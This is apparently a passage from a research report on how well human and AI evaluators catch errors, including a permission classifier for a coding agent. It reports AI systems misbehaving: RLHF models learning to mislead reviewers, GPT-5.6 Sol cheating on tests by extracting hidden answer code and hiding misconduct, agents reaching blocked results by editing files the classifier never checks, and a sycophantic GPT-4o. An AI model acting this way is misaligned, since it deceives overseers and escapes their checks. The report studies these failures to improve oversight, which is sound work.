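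In the table, an answer of "different" or "not sure" counts as a flag. The hit rate is the share of false matches that people flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true matches that they flagged.

| Threshold that the false match would pass | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people | 91.5% | 33% | 1.81 |
| Accepts 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 33% | 1.70 |
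| Accepts 1 in 100,000 | 79% | 33% | 1.24 |

The middle hit rate is calculated from the published d′ and c. People missed 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest. According to the paper's discussion, detection fell by more than half, but its figures show misses more than doubled.

This happens because a stricter threshold removes the false matches that look least alike, leaving the reviewer with those that most resemble true matches. Edakoth and colleagues also report that people's criterion changed, making them less inclined to answer "different" on the hardest pairs. But the volunteers saw all the pairs mixed together and could not tell which band a pair came from. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so it changes whenever one of them moves. The hardest false matches were 0.57 closer to the true matches than the easiest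 ones. If people's threshold stayed where it was, c would change by half of that, or 0.285. The observed change was 0.28, so there is no sign that people changed their standard.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, and this same kind of selection made judges look weak.

A stricter threshold is still safer overall. Among a million comparisons of different people, a threshold that accepts 1 in 1,000 lets through 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would miss about 88 of them at the measured rates. A threshold that accepts 1 in 100,000 lets through ten, and reviewers would miss about two. The second estimate is probably slightly low, since one of those ten pairs would be more similar than any pair in the experiment. Human review removes errors at both thresholds, but measuring reviewers at the loose threshold would overestimate how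 much they help at the strict one.

Volunteers also wrongly flagged a third of the true matches. These were the hardest true matches available, and nine of every twelve pairs showed different people, which may have made volunteers more likely to answer "different".

The experiment can't show whether people discriminate better than the algorithms. Every true match in it had a higher similarity score than every false match, so raising an algorithm's threshold would separate the test pairs perfectly. The volunteers' d′ of 1.24 on the hardest pairs corresponds to an AUC of about 0.81.

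Edakoth and colleagues recommend choosing algorithms partly by how well people catch their mistakes. In the strictest band, people missed about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% of those from another. But each algorithm contributed only three pairs to the band, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the difference, no matter how many people reviewed it.

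These results concern faces. Filtering should also make text harder to review when the filter and the reviewer rely on similar cues, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. A reviewer who checks information the filter doesn't use, such as a log of an agent's actions, may not find the remaining cases any harder.

### Answers trained to win approval

A filter lets through the most convincing of the errors that already exist, and training can produce new convincing errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that score well on a reward model based on people's preferences. If people sometimes prefer wrong answers that look right, training rewards those answers too.

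In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a limited time, such as 3 to 10 minutes, to decide whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these reviewers but no better at the tasks, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The rate at which reviewers approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task.

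Wen and colleagues call these approvals of wrong answers false positives, but they are misses for a reviewer whose job is to flag wrong answers. Part of the rise could reflect a more lenient threshold, if reviewers also approved a larger share of correct answers after the model was trained. The experiment is now mainly useful as an early demonstration of the problem, since the models and training methods have changed. Reviewers with more time might also do better.

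### Missing what is rare

People can miss more cases when those cases become rarer, even if the cases themselves stay the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to find targets in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This effect is separate from the effect of prevalence on precision.

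Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with ten people searching for tools in photographs of everyday objects. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Images with a tool | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

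Misses tripled while d′ stayed the same, which means people could distinguish images with tools from images without them just as well, but needed more evidence before reporting a tool. The d′ values match this closely partly by luck, because the lowest false-alarm rate is based on only about six errors.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the same explanation. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The average may overstate the shift, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

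Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff argued that people often notice the target but press the "absent" key out of habit. Another ten volunteers could press a key to correct their previous answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10% of targets at the three levels of prevalence, and rarity had no significant effect. This remedy did not work with realistic X-ray images of luggage, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as hard to reduce.

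In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Lapses alone don't explain Fleck and Mitroff's data. If people had ignored enough images to raise their misses from 10% to 31%, false alarms would have fallen to about 0.54%, but they fell to 0.06%.

Experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found this prevalence effect in trained airport staff. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for it in a hospital by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100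 cases in a session where half had cancer. The miss rate was 30% in ordinary work and 12% in the session, according to the trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

How often people spot a type of target may depend on how rare that type is, as well as on how common targets are overall. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, but the comparison is still relevant to reviewers who look for dozens of types of violation, because each type can be much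 rarer than violations as a whole.

Attempts to help people miss fewer rare targets have often just lowered their threshold for reporting one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews remedies that included forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

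For reviewers of AI outputs, the effect could go the other way. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether it was right. When people classify items one at a time without such feedback, they sometimes widen a category as examples become rarer, so they flag items more readily. Reviewing AI outputs is more like classification than visual search, and reviewers often don't find out whether they were right. Whichever way the effect goes, reviewers' results on a test set in which half the items are dangerous may not predict their results in ordinary work. Evans and colleagues' method of inserting known cases into the normal workload is a better check.

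### Clinicians and judges on incomplete questions

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, but for many AI outputs there is only expert opinion. Afrasyab (2026) studied whether medical chatbots recognise that they lack information they need (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*). Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, and collected answers from four models. A good answer was supposed to acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. A confident, definitive answer counted as unsafe.

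The same four models then judged all 200 answers. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers unsafe, which made it the second safest of the four. The other three judges rated 30% of its answers unsafe, and it ranked third on the whole panel's verdicts. Some of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. After allowing for that, its preference for its own answers was about 10 percentage points and not statistically significant. Across all four models, the preference for their own answers had a p-value of 0.04, but that is the lowest value the test can give, because it has only 24 possible arrangements.

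Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a doctor, labelled 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The independent clinicians considered 48% and 30% of the answers unsafe. The judges' shares on the same answers ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 34% for Grok 4.3. The estimated rate of unsafe answers therefore varied threefold between evaluators.

Readers can use the published counts to score each judge against each clinician separately, and the clinicians against each other in the same way.

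| Evaluator | Flagged, of 24 the stricter clinician rejected | Flagged, of 26 the stricter clinician accepted | H − F | Flagged, of 15 the more lenient clinician rejected | Flagged, of 35 the more lenient clinician accepted | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 | 2 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 2 | 0.26 | 7 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 | 0.42 | 7 | 7 | 0.27 |
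| Grok 4.3 | 15 | 2 | 0.55 | 10 | 7 | 0.47 |
| The other clinician | 13 | 2 | 0.46 | 13 | 11 | 0.55 |

Grok agreed with each clinician about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, so this sample gives no clear reason to think a second clinician would discriminate better than Grok. The agreement doesn't show that Grok is as good as a clinician, because all three could be wrong about the same answers.

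Adding more judges didn't reliably help. Of the 31 answers that all four judges accepted, the stricter clinician rejected 26% and the more lenient one 16%.

Afrasyab designed the study, paid for it through a company he founded and labelled some of the data, although the table above uses only the independent clinicians' labels. Many of the deletions also failed to create the intended problem. Of the 33 distinct prompts behind the 50 answers, 14 were still answerable and 7 were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which expressing medical uncertainty would make little sense. When Afrasyab kept only the answers to clinical questions that lacked necessary information, the judges were more lenient than the human majority by 29 percentage points, up from 21, so the faulty prompts don't explain the judges' leniency.

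### Law students and judges on legal reasoning

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model received the facts of each case and wrote assessments using three different prompts. Three senior law students and three language-model judges compared the assessments with the court's own reasoning. The language-model judges agreed with one another more than the students did on at least one of the main criteria.

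The judges agreed with one another more than the students did on how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Both groups agreed poorly on conciseness (0.08 for the judges and 0.11 for the students). The judges' comprehensiveness scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

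The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. An average of three people who barely agree is itself a noisy measure, which limits how well anything can correlate with it. If α is the agreement between single raters, the reliability of an average of k raters is approximately

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α = 0.09 and k = 3, the reliability is 0.23. Even a judge that scored the quality of every assessment exactly could be expected to reach a correlation of at most about 0.48, the square root of that reliability. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of this maximum. The calculation is rough because the ratings use a short scale, but it shows that the students' disagreement accounts for a good part of the gap.

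The students' alpha also understates their consistency. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all were near the top of the scale, where such agreement is likely by chance. Because the raters were students supervised by an expert, the study doesn't measure disagreement among practising experts.

The scores for individual steps are better evidence that the judges shared a blind spot. The students gave their lowest scores to the last step, which asks whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society. For two of the three prompts, the judges scored an earlier step lower than the last one. In one case, the court accepted limits on sending photocopies to prisoners, partly because checking many pages would overburden the staff. GPT-5.4's assessments missed this point.

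Despite these disagreements, every student and every judge ranked the three prompts in the same order. The study is therefore stronger evidence of which prompt produced the best reasoning than of how good that reasoning was.

### Is expert disagreement an error?

One view is that disagreement between raters is measurement error. Raters get tired, misread cases or lack the necessary knowledge, and when two of them disagree about whether an answer meets the same written criterion, at most one can be right. The usual remedy is to collect more labels and take the majority.

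Afrasyab also suggests that the two clinicians may have been applying different but defensible policies. One may think a chatbot should ask questions before advising, while the other accepts conditional advice that acknowledges the uncertainty. For example, a user with mild postpartum depression said she had good support and no harmful thoughts, and asked for a three-month plan. GPT-5.5 wrote a full plan without mentioning that information might be missing. Whether that is overconfident depends partly on how much a doctor would want to know first. If the clinicians disagreed because of their policies, a majority vote would only show which policy more panel members supported.

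The counts favour Afrasyab's explanation. The clinicians disagreed on 13 answers, and the same clinician was stricter on 11 of them. If the disagreements were slips equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because several answers came from the same prompts. But a consistent difference could also mean that one clinician misunderstood the criterion. Having each clinician label the same answers twice would separate noise from a stable difference, and asking for their reasons would help distinguish a difference in policy from a misunderstanding.

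The distinction matters because random errors in labels do less damage than differences in policy. Suppose a share p of the "dangerous" labels and a share q of the "harmless" labels are correct, and the label errors are unrelated to the judge's verdicts. Then

measured H − F = (p + q − 1) × true H − F

With p = 0.80 and q = 0.95, every judge's measured H − F is three quarters of its true value, so all the judges look worse than they are but stay in the same order. A difference in policy can change the order. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash came second against the stricter clinician and last against the more lenient one, although with so few answers this could be chance.

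A test with disputed labels can still support conclusions that hold under each expert's labels. For example, Grok had the highest H − F of the four judges against both clinicians. Both clinicians rejected 13 of the answers, and the published counts imply that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted 6 to 8 of these, while Grok accepted 3 to 5. No judge flagged more than 2 of the 24 answers that both clinicians accepted. The judges' leniency is therefore a weakness by either clinician's standard, not only a matter of policy.

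Experts tend to disagree about borderline cases, so using only the cases they agree on excludes many of the look-alikes. An evaluator will then seem to discriminate better than it does. Matched pairs avoid some of this difficulty, because two experts who draw the line in different places may still agree that removing a necessary warning made an answer worse.

An organisation that uses an evaluator still has to decide which outputs are acceptable. Once it has written down a policy, such as always asking for missing information before giving medical advice, a verdict that departs from the policy is an error for that organisation, even if a competent doctor would defend it. The labels then measure how well an evaluator follows the policy. Agreement among labellers doesn't show whether the policy keeps people safe.

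## Error rates of evaluators in use

Some evaluators already determine benchmark grades, whether a product launches, and whether an AI agent may run a command. Most published figures on their errors come from the organisations that build or operate them, and outsiders can rarely check the labels used to calculate those figures.

### A benchmark evaluator that flags many safe responses

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades AI models on how well their safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, unmodified and then rewritten as jailbreaks. A group of language-model judges checks each response for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. The judges then score whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and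 whether it gives usable help. In most categories, the top score on either scale makes the response a violation.

Compared with human labels, the evaluator judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, so H = 0.836 and F = 0.379. Its developers deliberately kept misses low at the cost of more false alarms, and they acknowledge that both rates are above their target. If a share π of a model's responses is truly unsafe, the evaluator will report

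observed = πH + (1 − π)F

| Truly unsafe responses | Reported as unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9% |
| 5% | 40.2% |
| 10% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 47.0% |

A model with twice as many unsafe responses as another could therefore score only 2.3 points worse. Solving for π gives a correction:

π = (observed − F) / (H − F)

Unlike the correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this one also adds back misses, but it is very sensitive to errors in F. If F were 35.9%, an observed rate of 40.2% would be corrected to 9.0% instead of 5%.

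The formula gives impossible negative rates when applied to the benchmark's own results. The evaluator flagged 11.08% of responses to unmodified requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks, which the formula corrects to −59% and −42%. Role-play and templates, the most successful category of attack, had a reported rate of 35.7%, still below the supposed false-alarm rate.

The published error rates therefore can't apply to the full run. An observed rate is a weighted average of H and F, so F can't exceed it unless the evaluator flags safe responses more often than hazardous ones. In the full run, F was probably at most 11% on unmodified requests and 19% on jailbreaks.

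The most likely explanation is that the mix of responses differed. The 859 labelled responses came from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 models, and may have included fewer plain refusals than the full run. Plain refusals are easy to classify, so a set with fewer of them would have a higher F.

The labels have weaknesses too. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on which were violations (0.88), but less well on the two component scores (0.54 and 0.63). Only one person labelled the rest. The developers also chose the evaluator using these responses, which tends to make its measured error rates lower than they would be on new responses of the same kind.

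### Grading against a reference system

The correction also fails when the evaluator's error rates differ between systems. Suppose two models each give 5% unsafe responses, but the evaluator flags 40% of one model's safe responses and 30% of the other's, perhaps because their styles differ. With H unchanged, the reported rates would be 42.2% and 32.7%. Correcting both with the average F of 37.9% would give estimates of 9.4% and −11.4%.

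Maple and colleagues grade each model by dividing its violation rate by that of a fixed reference model. They argue that this removes some of the evaluator's error, because the same evaluator judges both models, but acknowledge that it can't remove errors that vary between models.

If H and F are the same for every model, the ranking is correct, because the observed rate rises with the true one. The ratios are still wrong, because false alarms raise both the numerator and the denominator. The benchmark grades a model "Very Good" if its ratio is at most 0.5, "Good" below 1.5, "Fair" below 3 and "Poor" from 3 upwards. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%. If the published error rates held and the reference model gave 5% unsafe responses, a model with no unsafe responses would have a ratio of 0.94 and one with 49% would have a ratio of about 1.5, so every model between them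 would be "Good". A model with only unsafe responses would be "Fair", at 2.1. The lower F in the full run reduces this compression, but by an unknown amount.

Subtraction works better than division here because F cancels out if it is the same in both measurements. The benchmark's "resilience gap" is such a difference, the 7.57-point rise in reported violations under attack. But Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, so F may change under attack. In the extreme case, a rise in F from 11.08% to 18.65% would produce the whole gap even if every response were safe.

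The way the developers chose the requests may have added false alarms. They kept only requests for which their evaluator had flagged the responses of at least two of 12 models, then favoured those with the most responses judged safe. If F were 5% and errors were independent, a request that every model handled safely would pass the first filter 12% of the time, and the second would favour it. Two people then checked that the remaining requests had a clear harmful purpose, but this check wouldn't show whether the flags were correct.

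MLCommons has withheld each model's results by type of harm, partly because it can't yet give margins of error that include the evaluator's mistakes.

### Three time horizons for one model

A single boundary between two kinds of case can matter more than an average error rate. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR based its estimate on more than 100 coding tasks.

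GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which by METR's definition means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

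| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

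The spread comes from the choice of scoring rule, so it doesn't mean that METR's evaluators misclassified any runs. It does mean that errors in detecting cheating could change the estimate a great deal. Under the usual rule, an undetected exploit counts as a success and raises the estimate, while a legitimate shortcut mistaken for cheating lowers it. METR's post gives no rate for either error.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

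In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why the update passed review.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

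OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trials included the same kind of ratings, so they may have had the same weakness. If people rate flattery highly, a more flattering model scores better in the trials. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

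The episode is good evidence that average user approval can miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence for trusting expert testers over measurements, because the testers' false-alarm rate is unknown. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let qualitative concerns block a launch.

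### A deployed classifier with both error rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files. It originally asked users to approve these actions, and they accepted 93% of the requests. In "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's misses and false alarms separately.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

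| Stage | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real unauthorised actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. On the real actions, d′ rises from 2.9 to 3.6 and c from −0.07 to 0.85, so the classifier seems more discriminating and more reluctant to block. But the gain in discrimination is uncertain, because d_a, a measure that allows for unequal spread, would rise only from 2.8 to 2.9 if the evidence for dangerous actions varied twice as much as the evidence for harmless ones.

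The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. It is also unknown how often dangerous actions occur. If one in 1,000 actions reaching the classifier were dangerous, a million actions would produce about 830 correct blocks, 170 misses and 4,000 false alarms, so about 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. That may be acceptable here, because the agent usually needs just one retry after a false alarm.

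In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Models tested on the *SameFact* benchmark also had more trouble with limits on scope and consent than with explicit rules.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent nor hostile text in a file could lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't. Adding them back made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. But without them, it can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

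### The same classifier on harder cases

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from ordinary work, most of which is probably easy to approve. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the authorised targets closely resembled unauthorised ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job when the system also lists similar jobs belonging to other people.

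The classifier evaluated 160 of the agent's actions. It blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe ones (29.7%) and 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%), so H − F was −0.02. Overall, it did no better on these look-alikes than blocking at random.

Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the workload was deliberately different. Some of the false alarms may also reflect different policies. Their labels counted an action as safe if it affected only the right targets, even when the request was vague, whereas Anthropic designed the classifier to treat vague requests as insufficient permission. The difference in policy can't explain the misses, since a stricter policy should have blocked more unauthorised actions.

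Another 93 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without a check. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited a file listing jobs or stored data instead, with the same effect. Of these edits, 51 were unsafe. With these edits included, the results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | H − F |
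|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 | 0.36 |
| Delete code branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Restart services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 | −0.08 |
| Delete stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 | −0.18 |

Auto mode did discriminate when the task was cancelling jobs, though this isn't visible in the overall figure. Some of the other groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. A language model labelled the actions using the list of authorised targets, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

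### Comparisons that report only one kind of error

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a later version of auto mode with human approval. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

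The difference is too large to dismiss, but the article gives no false-alarm rate for either side of this study. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers would, because they weren't working on their own projects.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have involved different work. Also, if the safety systems flagged a larger share of harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if harm were equally common in both modes.

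In a third test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its environment, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. This suggests the improvement wasn't limited to known attacks. But without the false-alarm rates before and after the change, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much from stricter blocking.

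The opposite gap can occur when a developer describes only false alarms. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A reader would also need to know how the miss rate changed to tell whether the newer classifiers discriminate better.

### Misses that nobody has found

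Observing an evaluator in use reveals only the errors that someone notices. Anthropic's 52 unauthorised actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody recognised. If such actions made up half of all dangerous actions and the classifier missed 40% of them, its true miss rate would be about 28%, rather than the published 17%.

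How quickly people find a fault also depends on how visible it is. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the change in GPT-4o affected ordinary conversations. A fault that appeared only in rare situations could last much longer.

A count of blocked actions doesn't show how many of them were dangerous. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checked 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. The Gusto figure is therefore compatible with a classifier that stopped nothing dangerous.

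A fall in detected misbehaviour is also ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misconduct. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to evade detection. METR says outsiders can't tell whether this has happened from ordinary pre-release tests, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

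Reviewing a random sample of the actions that an evaluator passed would give a direct estimate of its misses, provided the reviewers could recognise them, but it would take a lot of work. In the earlier example of a million actions, the 170 misses are spread among about 995,000 approvals, or about one in 5,900. Reviewers would have to check about 176,000 approved actions to find 30 misses. Planting known dangerous actions in normal work takes much less work, but it measures misses only for the kinds of danger that someone thought to plant.
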